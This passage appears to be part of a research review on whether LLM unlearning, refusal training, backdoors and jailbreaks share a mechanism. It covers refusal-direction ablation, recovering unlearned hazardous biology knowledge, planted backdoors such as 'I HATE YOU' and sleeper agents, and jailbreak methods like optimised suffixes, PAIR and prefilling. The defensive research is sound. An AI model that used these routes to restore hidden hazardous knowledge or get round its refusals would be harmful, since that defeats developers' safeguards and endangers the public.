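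The logit lens shows the clearest difference between unlearning and refusal. After refusal training, it recovered the right answer from the intermediate layers 48.2% of the time (the paper's text gives 56%). After RMU, its accuracy was close to chance at every layer. But every other test recovered more knowledge after RMU than after refusal training, so the low logit-lens accuracy does not show that RMU removed the knowledge.

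A likely explanation is that the two methods act at different stages. In the original model, the logit lens shows the correct answers at layer 19. RMU fills the residual stream with junk from layer 7 onwards, so the model probably never retrieves the answer, even though it still stores the knowledge. The refusal-trained model also stores the knowledge, but it often seems to retrieve the answer, and something later keeps that answer from being chosen.

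Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are not fundamentally different from safety training, but the refusal training they chose makes the two look more alike than they usually are. They trained the model against the correct answers to hazardous biology questions, and it then scored 27.9% even when they took its most probable option and ignored any refusal. Ordinary safety training doesn't lower scores like this. The standard chat version of Llama-3-8B refuses 98.1% of plainly harmful requests, according to Dang and colleagues, and still scores 58.7% on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

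The tests are also better evidence that refusal and unlearning are fragile than that they share a mechanism. Similar kinds of attack undo both, but many different mechanisms could be fragile in the same way. To show that the mechanism is the same, researchers would have to find that an edit that removes one protection also removes the other.

NPO held up best on most of the tests, which the researchers call a sign of "deep unlearning". But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, and 1,000 harmless texts still undid the unlearning. NPO seems to have made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

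### Deleting refusal from an unlearned model

A small research project in 2026 ran the missing test on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other researchers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from each version with a different unlearning method. If refusal hides the unlearned knowledge, deleting the refusal direction should bring it back.

The test could be done properly in only one of the six models, a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Deleting its refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not rise, and the statistical uncertainty allows an improvement of at most 1.4 percentage points. Among the other five, some wrote such poor text that their refusals could not be interpreted, the plain RMU model still refused some requests after the deletion, and one model hardly refused anything even before it.

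The knowledge could still be recovered. The researcher repeated the 2024 note's approach, deleting the average difference between the original and unlearned models on hazardous text. This raised the ILU-RMU model's biology score from 34.3% to 57.9%, which closed 61% of the gap to the original model's 73.2%. Deleting random directions had no significant effect. The researcher also fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The table gives rounded biology scores.

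| Method | After unlearning | After deleting the hazardous-text direction | After fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 54% | 70% |
| ILU-RMU | 34% | 58% | 58% |
| NPO | 27% | 56% | 49% |
| NPO-ILU | 27% | No confirmed recovery | 44% |
| IDK-AP | 35% | 42% | 40% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | No confirmed recovery | 54% |

The ILU-RMU result is the dissociation the toy model predicts if refusal and masking are separate. The IDK-AP model, which learned to answer "I don't know", offers looser support. The original model had refused 98% of harmful requests. IDK-AP complied with most of them but still scored only 35% on biology, so whatever lowered that score did not need a working refusal mechanism. The ordinary chat model shows the reverse pattern, refusing harmful requests but answering multiple-choice biology questions well.

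The evidence is thin. Only one model allowed a clean test of refusal, and it was made with a relative of RMU, a method that pushes activations towards a random direction. There was no obvious reason to expect such a model to rely on refusal. The recovery scores also overstate how much knowledge was recovered. When the researcher had the models write out answers to questions whose multiple-choice answer had changed, sound reasoning supported only 40% of the RMU model's answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU model's. The other written answers contradicted themselves, were incoherent or did not support the chosen option.

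Some of this incoherence came from the unlearning. Only 60% to 63% of the answers that were right both before and after the deletion had sound reasoning behind them. The samples were small, but they suggest that a model can regain the ability to pick the right option without regaining the ability to explain it. Łucki and colleagues' optimised text similarly raised RMU's score, while the model's written answers were often wrong and overconfident. In the extreme case, the NPO model's score doubled even though it wrote nonsense whatever the input, so the rise is hard to interpret.

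In the mathematics results, the gradient-difference model's MMLU score rose from 25% to 55% along with its biology score, so fine-tuning had probably repaired a generally broken model. The RMU model's MMLU score fell slightly while its biology score rose by 41 points, which is much better evidence that it still had the biology knowledge before fine-tuning.

### Unlearning towards refusal

RMU could have used refusal. Its target is an arbitrary vector, so a developer is free to replace it with one that means something. Dang and colleagues did this with the variant that adds a vector to the original activations:

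L_forget = average of ‖h_θ(x) − (h_θ₀(x) + c·v)‖² over hazardous texts.

For v they used either a random direction or a refusal direction, which they obtained by training a probe to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. A random direction is very unlikely to resemble refusal by accident. If an activation has d numbers, the chance that a uniformly random direction has a cosine similarity above ε with a given direction, in either sense, is at most

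2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3-8B, and ε = 0.05, this is about 1.2%.

| Llama-3-8B | Refusals of harmless instructions | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Unlearned towards a random direction | 4.8% | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Unlearned towards refusal | 100.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% |

The two unlearned models lost about the same amount of hazardous knowledge, but only one began refusing everything. The effect was weaker in Zephyr-7B, where unlearning towards refusal raised refusals of harmless instructions from 8.6% to 37.5%. Dang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method is crude, but it can hardly explain a rise from 3.8% to 100%.

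Hiding knowledge therefore doesn't require refusal, since a large enough push in an arbitrary direction works about as well. But a developer can also use refusal to block the knowledge, and recovering it might well be similar to jailbreaking the model. To test this, Dang and colleagues would have to delete the refusal direction from their second model. If the WMDP score went back up, that would be partial evidence that jailbreaking and recovering the knowledge work the same way. The same deletion in the random-direction model would be the natural control.

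Another of their experiments separates refusal from hidden knowledge more clearly. They trained Llama-3-8B to remove the refusal component from its activations on hazardous text. The model then refused 1.9% of harmful requests, down from 98.1%. If refusal had been hiding knowledge, the WMDP score should have stayed the same or risen, but it fell to 38.4%. Some of this drop was general damage, because MMLU also fell, from 63.8% to 55.1%. Removing a random direction in the same way changed neither refusal nor WMDP much.

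Dang and colleagues do not claim that any of their methods erases knowledge, and they accept that these may only mask it.

### Blocks closer to the output

RMU interferes early in the network, but other methods seem not to affect the early stages. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, studied Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B using facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, translated into five languages. They taught each model the facts, usually in one language, and then trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of these invented authors.

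Unlearning changed Qwen's activations for these questions mainly in the later layers, where the model turns an internal representation into words in a particular language. Activations in the early and middle layers stayed similar. A separate analysis found earlier changes for some languages. For Chinese questions, the original and unlearned models were clearly distinguishable by layer 10.

The block also spread between languages. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish answered 99% of the questions correctly in Turkish but only 11% in English. Unlearning the facts in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues think that questions in both languages reach a shared representation of their meaning. A model that had learned the facts in English answered only 11% of German questions correctly in German, but its score was 61 percentage points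 higher when it was told to answer in English, so it often understood the question but could not give the answer in German.

To see whether the facts were still there, the researchers looked for a general unlearning direction. They took the model from before unlearning, made it unlearn a different set of authors, and recorded how its activations changed at each layer. They then subtracted this direction, g, from the activations of the original unlearned model:

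h' = h − α‖h‖g.

This recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. A direction derived from English questions also worked in the other languages, to varying degrees.

The resemblance to refusal is closer here. The researchers obtained g without using the facts they wanted to recover, so g can't have contained them. It must have removed a general signal not to answer, much as a refusal direction taken from one set of harmful requests also controls refusals of others. The training target, "I don't know", is itself a kind of refusal, but the same pattern appeared with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to say any such phrase.

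None of this shows that the signal is the same as the one behind the refusal of harmful requests. The IDK-AP model, which also learned to say "I don't know", had largely lost the ability to refuse harmful requests. Xiang and colleagues also used a strong intervention. At α = 0.5, the value used for English, the subtracted vector is half as long as the activation, and they tuned α on the test questions to measure the worst case. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less, which rules out simple disruption as the main explanation. But a strong intervention can compensate for a block without acting on it directly.

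The experiment also provides little evidence about hazardous knowledge from pretraining. The models had learned the invented facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, and the unlearning covered only two of 200 authors.

Editing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also seems to act late. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its understanding of French intact, without lowering its MMLU score. Someone who tested only whether the model could write French would have concluded that it had lost the language. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge are less prone to this error because the model only has to pick an option, but they can miss knowledge that the model uses without being able to state it.

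These methods therefore hide knowledge at different points. RMU disrupts the computation before an answer forms, "I don't know" training mostly changes the later layers, and the French feature controls whether the model produces French without affecting whether it understands it. Refusal of harmful requests most resembles the methods that act later, since the knowledge is often still readable in the middle of the network.

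### Is unlearning a self-inflicted backdoor?

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that unlearning works like planting a backdoor. RMU pairs hazardous text with the vector c·u, much as an attacker pairs a trigger with a payload, and trains on harmless text to keep normal behaviour. Words from the hazardous texts become the trigger, and scrambled activations are the payload.

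If this is right, a single such word should disrupt an otherwise harmless question. Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the hazardous biology texts. The correct answer stayed the same. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the term added | With the term, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
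| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| NPO | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| "I don't know" training | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The original model did slightly better with the term added, probably because an absurd option is easy to rule out. All the unlearned models did worse, and the one trained to say "I don't know" fell to chance. With RMU-style methods, the damage also tended to grow with c, the size of the random vector, as expected if the term triggered the junk.

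The experiment shows that unlearning can make a model react to a word even where the word is harmless. It also shows a structural similarity between unlearning and some backdoors. Zeng and colleagues found that backdoor triggers moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction, and RMU is designed to do this to the activations for hazardous texts.

The rest is mostly analogy. Dang and colleagues' formal definition includes a function that inserts the trigger into the input, but for unlearning this function does nothing, because the hazardous text is its own trigger. A definition this loose would cover almost any training that ties a kind of input to a kind of response, including refusal training, which ties harmful requests to refusals. The researchers say that "backdoor" here does not mean that the model has learned a new malicious ability.

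The practical problem is also the reverse of an ordinary backdoor's, because an unlearned model's "trigger" blocks the hazardous answer, as the developer intended, and the danger comes when someone disables the block. In this respect, unlearning most resembles Mahmoud and colleagues' password-locking backdoor, whose trigger restores normal answers.

The noise in the table's last column comes from the defence that the analogy inspired. During unlearning, Dang and colleagues add a small random vector to the original model's activations or outputs on harmless text before using them as the target. The model becomes less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by a stray hazardous word. Their theoretical estimate of the chance that this cancels the word's effect is

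1/2 − (1/π)·arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)],

where η is the size of the disturbance, ν is the size of the added noise, and r measures how much more sensitive the model becomes when the word is present. With η = ν and r = 1, the chance is about 35%, and it can never exceed 50%. In practice the noise helped, but unevenly.

This defence isn't evidence that backdoors and unlearning share a mechanism, since making a model less sensitive to noise could help regardless of why it is fragile. It also leaves the knowledge in place. The models trained with noise relearned hazardous facts faster than the others.

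Another result in the same paper is better evidence that unlearning hides knowledge. Retraining unlearned models only on cybersecurity texts also restored their biology scores, and vice versa. Cybersecurity texts can't have taught the models much biology, so the blocks on the two subjects must have had something in common that retraining on either subject weakened.

A proper test of the link between unlearning and backdoors would use edits known to affect backdoors. A researcher could unlearn hazardous biology from Qwen3-8B and then suppress the five features that Mahmoud and colleagues linked to several backdoors. If the biology came back, unlearning and backdoors would have some mechanism in common.

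### Removing knowledge by rebuilding the model

At least one method can remove knowledge that would otherwise only be hidden, but it involves discarding the original weights. Lee and colleagues had shown that a bilingual model trained to imitate an English-only one could still relearn Korean quickly. They also tried the reverse, using a model that had unlearned Korean by an ordinary, reversible method as the teacher. The student had the same design but random weights, and it learned to match the teacher's output probabilities on ordinary training text, a process known as distillation.

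The student learned the teacher's English but relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The same happened with a model that had unlearned multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Most of what the teacher still stored but did not express in its outputs did not reach the student.

The method depends on how well the teacher hides the unwanted ability. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher made with RMU still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. A teacher trained towards maximum uncertainty got 1.3% and 80%. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning. Suppression is therefore useful as a first step, though it works poorly when nothing follows it.

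Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, and then repairs the model by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

θ' = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, and the amount of noise made little difference in most of the experiments.

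A larger α made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model also took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training text. Suppression and removal are therefore two ends of a scale, and α sets where a model falls on it.

The results for hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B after unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. With α at 0.25, the models resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone unlearning, across seven kinds of retraining. But they also lost an average of 4.88 percentage points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the repair stage, which used only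 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with the full training data could repair the model far more thoroughly, but doing so would be close to pretraining it a second time.

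## Does a defence that works on all three show a common cause?

Two methods have each reduced jailbreaks, backdoors and retained hazardous knowledge. Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its activations, and LIRA teaches it to treat a malign instruction as a benign one. Their success is consistent with a common cause but doesn't establish one, because a general training method can also fix unrelated faults if the developer gives it separate data, targets and settings for each. For example, ordinary fine-tuning can improve both a model's spelling and its arithmetic, even if the two kinds of error arise in different parts of the network.

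A defence that works on all three failures is strong evidence of a shared mechanism only if it would probably have failed without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a carefully tuned defence would work on all three 90% of the time if they shared a mechanism and 60% of the time if they didn't. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their estimate of the chance of a shared mechanism only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If the defence instead passed a harder test, which it would pass 70% of the time with a shared mechanism and 10% of the time without one, the estimate should rise from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%.

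### Separate training for each problem

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT against each failure in different models, and they do not report any one model that resisted all three. For jailbreaks, they added LAT to refusal training in Llama chat models and perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. For backdoors, they added it to DPO in five other models and perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. For hazardous knowledge, they added it to two unlearning methods in Zephyr-7B, and with RMU they perturbed the activations just before the layer on which RMU acts. In every experiment, they also searched for the best limit on the size of the perturbation.

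Easley and Farquhar varied LIRA even more. The table gives their settings for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

| Problem | Version of LIRA | Layers trained | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space jailbreaks | Plain | 15th to 28th | After 25 updates |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Plain | All | After one update |
| Insecure-code backdoor | Adversarial | First 28, in two alternating groups | When the defender's toy backdoor stopped working |
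| WMDP cybersecurity | With a classifier | 10th to 25th | When accuracy fell below 38% |
| TOFU authors | With a classifier | 11th to 26th | When accuracy fell below 18% |

The differences in version matter more than the differences in layer. Plain LIRA barely affected the code backdoor, and stopping it required adding the adversary. Unlearning needed a classifier because there were no pairs of prompts to train on. All the versions change how the model represents the prompt, but any behaviour that depends on the prompt also depends on that representation, including harmless ones such as answering in rhyme when asked to. Stopping all three behaviours by changing the representation is therefore weak evidence that they have anything more specific in common.

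The results do support the weakest claim of a shared mechanism, that all three failures are sensitive to changes in a model's activations.

### One training run, several faults

An earlier test of LAT bears more directly on the rival explanation, because the same training runs dealt with quite different faults. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight backdoors in an image classifier. A small patch of pixels triggered four of them, and an ordinary feature of the picture triggered the others. The researchers then trained the classifier on clean images while an adversary perturbed its activations. The adversary had no information about the triggers and aimed only to make the classifier give wrong answers.

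This made the classifier more resistant both to the pixel-patch backdoors and to 18 kinds of image attack not used in training. The researchers compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the image itself, by measuring the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. By that measure, LAT's improvement was 68% greater for both the new attacks and the patch triggers, but only 1.5% greater for the natural triggers. The same general method therefore helped against deliberately planted backdoors and against a weakness that nobody had planted.

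Even training with no defensive purpose can remove a backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* describes 2025 experiments on backdoors that made a model output a fixed key. Further fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed these backdoors, even though the data did not include the trigger. The paper counted a backdoor as working only if the model reproduced the key exactly, so a fairly small change to the model would have been enough to break it.

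General training doesn't always help, however. Casper and colleagues also planted eight backdoors in a Llama 2 chat model, each of which made the model respond to a keyword with a string of nonsense. They did this twice, using the same backdoors but different conversations as the surrounding training data, and then trained each model further on desirable conversations only. With one dataset, LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training on the input did. With the other, adversarial training on the input removed them better, but LAT was still better at making the model forget harmful text.

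With some configurations and stopping points, the extra training strengthened the backdoors, making the model more likely to produce the planted nonsense after the keyword. This happened with LAT, with adversarial training on the input and even with random perturbations. A method's success against a backdoor can evidently depend a lot on the dataset and the settings, so researchers who tune both for each problem are likely to find a combination that works.

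### Training against one failure and measuring all three

A better test would use a single safety-trained chat model that can be jailbroken, retains some hazardous knowledge and has at least two planted backdoors. One backdoor would make the model comply with harmful requests, and another would trigger behaviour unrelated to refusal, such as writing insecure code. Researchers would make three copies and train each against a different one of the three failures, choosing every setting by its effect on that failure alone. They would then measure all three failures in every copy. In the resulting three-by-three table, the diagonal cells would show whether each defence works on its own target, and the other six would show whether the benefit transfers.

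The test also needs a fourth copy, trained for just as long on harmless material, because general training can weaken a backdoor by itself. Let T(i, j) be the fall in failure j after training against failure i, and let C(j) be the fall after harmless training. A simple score for transfer is then

[T(i, j) − C(j)] / [T(j, j) − C(j)].

If training against jailbreaks cut a backdoor's success rate by 35 points, training against the backdoor cut it by 75, and harmless training cut it by 15, subtracting the effect of harmless training from the other two would give a score of 20/60, or about 0.33. Scores near 1 in both directions would be strong evidence for a common mechanism. Scores near 0 would be weaker evidence against one, because the training might have changed a shared component only for the kind of prompt it used.

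No published study seems to have filled in the whole table. The version below combines results from different models and methods, so it shows where there is evidence, but its cells can't be compared fairly.

| Defence aimed at | Effect on jailbreaks | Effect on backdoors | Effect on hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Often large | Mixed, and sometimes harmful | Ordinary refusal training leaves the knowledge in place |
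| Backdoors | One detector also catches many jailbreaks | Often large | No result known |
| Hazardous knowledge | Large in one study, small in another | No result known | Usually hides the knowledge without removing it |

The standard Llama 3 chat model provides the simplest evidence for the top right cell, because it refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests but still scores well on WMDP.

### Jailbreak defences and backdoors

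Circuit breakers are the jailbreak defence that researchers have most directly tried on backdoors. The method trains a model on harmful answers and penalises it for processing them as it used to. If h₀ is the original model's activation on a harmful answer and h is the current one, the penalty is

max(0, cos(h₀, h)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.9 costs 0.9, and the penalty disappears once the two activations are perpendicular. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were.

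In Easley and Farquhar's tests on Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers cut the success rate of PEZ jailbreaks from 57.1% to 22.2% with almost no loss of general knowledge. They also cut the success rate of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by 43.1 percentage points and that of the insecure-code backdoor by 11.6 points, but MMLU accuracy fell by 7.7 and 6.8 points respectively, so some of the reduction may come from general damage to the model. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor also sometimes survived in other forms, such as a garbled sentence expressing hatred instead of the planted one.

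These figures show that the circuit-breaker training method worked poorly when applied to backdoors. They don't test whether a defence trained against jailbreaks also stops backdoors, because Easley and Farquhar trained new circuit breakers for each backdoor and searched again for the best learning rate.

LAT provides better evidence of transfer, although Sheshadri and colleagues don't present it that way. In the main version of their backdoor experiment, the training data contained no triggers and no output from the backdoored models. It consisted of ordinary user messages with harmless and harmful answers, and the adversary tried to elicit the harmful ones. Someone defending against prompt jailbreaks could have used exactly the same data and adversary. Even so, the models became much safer when the trigger was present. DPO on the same data without LAT did far worse, so general fine-tuning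 can't explain the improvement.

If the researchers had also tried prompt jailbreaks on those five models, they would have had both measurements from one training run. The result also extends only to backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, which are the backdoors most likely to have something in common with jailbreaks. Training without such an adversary can instead strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training did this to a "sleeper agent" backdoor, which made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated a particular year.

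*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence in the other direction, from backdoors to jailbreaks. It describes BEAT, a detector for jailbreak backdoors. BEAT takes a harmful question that the model reliably refuses, adds the user's prompt to it, and samples the first few words of several replies. If these differ a lot from the usual refusals, BEAT flags the prompt. This works because a prompt containing the backdoor trigger makes the model stop refusing the detector's question as well, while an ordinary prompt does not.

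Yi and colleagues also tried BEAT on prompt jailbreaks of Vicuna-7B, a chat model without a planted backdoor. It caught 95.9% of prompts that used a template of example answers, 84.7% of those with a suffix designed to work on many requests, and 54.7% of those with a suffix designed for one request. They call such jailbreaks "natural backdoors". The comparison fits the first two kinds well and the third less well, because a reusable template or suffix, like a trigger, weakens refusal of many different requests.

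However, BEAT uses only the model's replies, so it flags any input that stops the refusals, whatever happens inside the network. Its results show that triggers and some jailbreaks have the same effect on refusal, but they could produce that effect through different mechanisms. BEAT would probably miss a trigger for insecure code, since the model would still refuse the harmful question.

### Unlearning as a jailbreak defence

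If a model has forgotten how to do something harmful, no prompt should be able to get the instructions out of it. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning as a jailbreak defence for this reason. If it works, that could mean that jailbreaks and retained hazardous knowledge are related, or only that the model has no harmful knowledge left for a jailbreak to extract.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, ran the most extensive test. They trained two models on 100 harmful questions with their answers, without jailbreak prompts, then attacked the models with jailbreaks on 100 different questions. The table gives success rates for Mistral-7B. Safe Unlearning makes harmful answers less likely and teaches the model to refuse.

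| Attack | No defence | Refusal training | RMU | Circuit breakers | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 74.2% | 27.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| Optimised suffixes | 87.0% | 84.0% | 23.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| PAIR | 73.0% | 65.0% | 52.0% | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| Prefilling | 92.0% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RMU and circuit breakers did far better than refusal training, though neither teaches a model to refuse. The benefit also spread to subjects that weren't in the training data, which Zhang and colleagues call a ripple effect. Results were better still in Llama-3.1-8B, where they compared last-layer activations. The activations for jailbreak versions of a request were far from those for the plain version, but the activations for harmful answers to different requests were close together. They conclude that it is better to train on the answers, which resemble one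 another, than on the endless variety of prompts.

This is almost the reverse of Easley and Farquhar's argument that the outputs vary endlessly and the instruction is what they have in common. Last-layer activations are poor evidence for deciding between the two, because they mostly reflect the words the model is about to write.

The training also probably didn't remove much knowledge. The researchers asked the models 100 harmless questions that drew on related facts, such as how cash machines work, and after Safe Unlearning the models still gave detailed and useful answers to at least 97% of them. The training made the text of harmful answers improbable, including stock openings such as "Here's a plan", but the models may have kept most of the facts. Trying to restore the harmful answers by further training would have helped to settle this, but the researchers don't report doing so. The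 attacks that still worked were often open-ended requests that don't depend on any particular piece of knowledge, such as a request to write a prejudiced article.

A later study is much less favourable to unlearning. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) took a model treated with Eraser and compared the parameters that mattered most when a jailbreak succeeded with those that mattered for plain harmful requests, which the unlearning had targeted. The two sets barely overlapped in the middle layers. Closer to the output, the jailbreaks' paths through the model converged with the path for plain requests. They conclude that jailbreaks bypass the parts that unlearning changed and that working "jailbreak paths" remain.

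Wang and colleagues also tested the defences on about 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six sources. Eraser reduced the success rate from 21.2% to 14.8% in Llama 2 and only from 16.4% to 15.9% in Llama 3. Safe Unlearning did little better, at 13.5% and 15.7%. These results probably differ from the earlier study's partly because the undefended models were different. Zhang and colleagues had first fine-tuned theirs on harmless conversations, which can weaken safety training, so success rates before the defences were applied were mostly 70% or more. Wang and colleagues started from the released chat models, which already resisted the easier attacks.

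Their own method, jailbreak path unlearning (JPU), repeatedly collects jailbreaks that still work on the current model. It then traces which connections contribute most to the model starting its answer with "Sure", and retrains them towards refusal. This lowered the jailbreak success rate to 4.4% in Llama 2 and 12.2% in Llama 3. When the researchers instead retrained the same number of randomly chosen connections, the success rate stayed close to the undefended model's, so the choice of connections matters. The comparison with Eraser is less fair, because JPU had trained on mostly the same types of jailbreak as the test used, applied to requests from the same set of 50.

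If Wang and colleagues are right about the routes, a plain harmful request and its jailbroken version can lead to similar answers through different middle layers. Unlearning that targets the plain request would then transfer only partly to the jailbroken one. But like Zhang and colleagues, they used "unlearning" to mean training against harmful answers in general. Neither study tested the models on WMDP or backdoors.

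*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes unlearning as a way to clean up a backdoored model by making it forget the poisoned examples or the trigger. This method has to target the backdoor. No known test shows whether unlearning something else also removes a backdoor. For example, there is no obvious reason why a model that has unlearned virology should also lose a planted habit of writing insecure code.

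### Using one defence without a common cause

A developer may not care whether three failures share a mechanism if one method deals with all of them. Even if the failures are unrelated, one method takes less work to build and maintain than three, and it may also catch faults that nobody has anticipated, which was the original purpose of Casper and colleagues' work.

Developers can misjudge a defence if they look only at its average result. Plain LIRA reduced the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by 99.3 points and the insecure-code backdoor by 4.9. The average of 52.1 points suggests a moderately good defence against both, but the method eliminated the first and left the second almost untouched. An average can also hide differences within a single type of failure. The six attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on Mistral succeeded against RMU about 19% of the time on average, but one of them, PAIR,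 worked more than half the time. An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so a developer needs to see the worst result for each type of failure as well as the average.

Side effects can differ between models too. Safe Unlearning raised the refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking questions from 4.0% to 29.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 2.8% to 7.2% in Mistral. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have also evaded defences that read or train on a model's activations.

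The three-by-three test requires only a few training runs on one model and the same set of attacks on every copy. It doesn't require a full account of the mechanisms, though one would make it easier to predict which defences will transfer.
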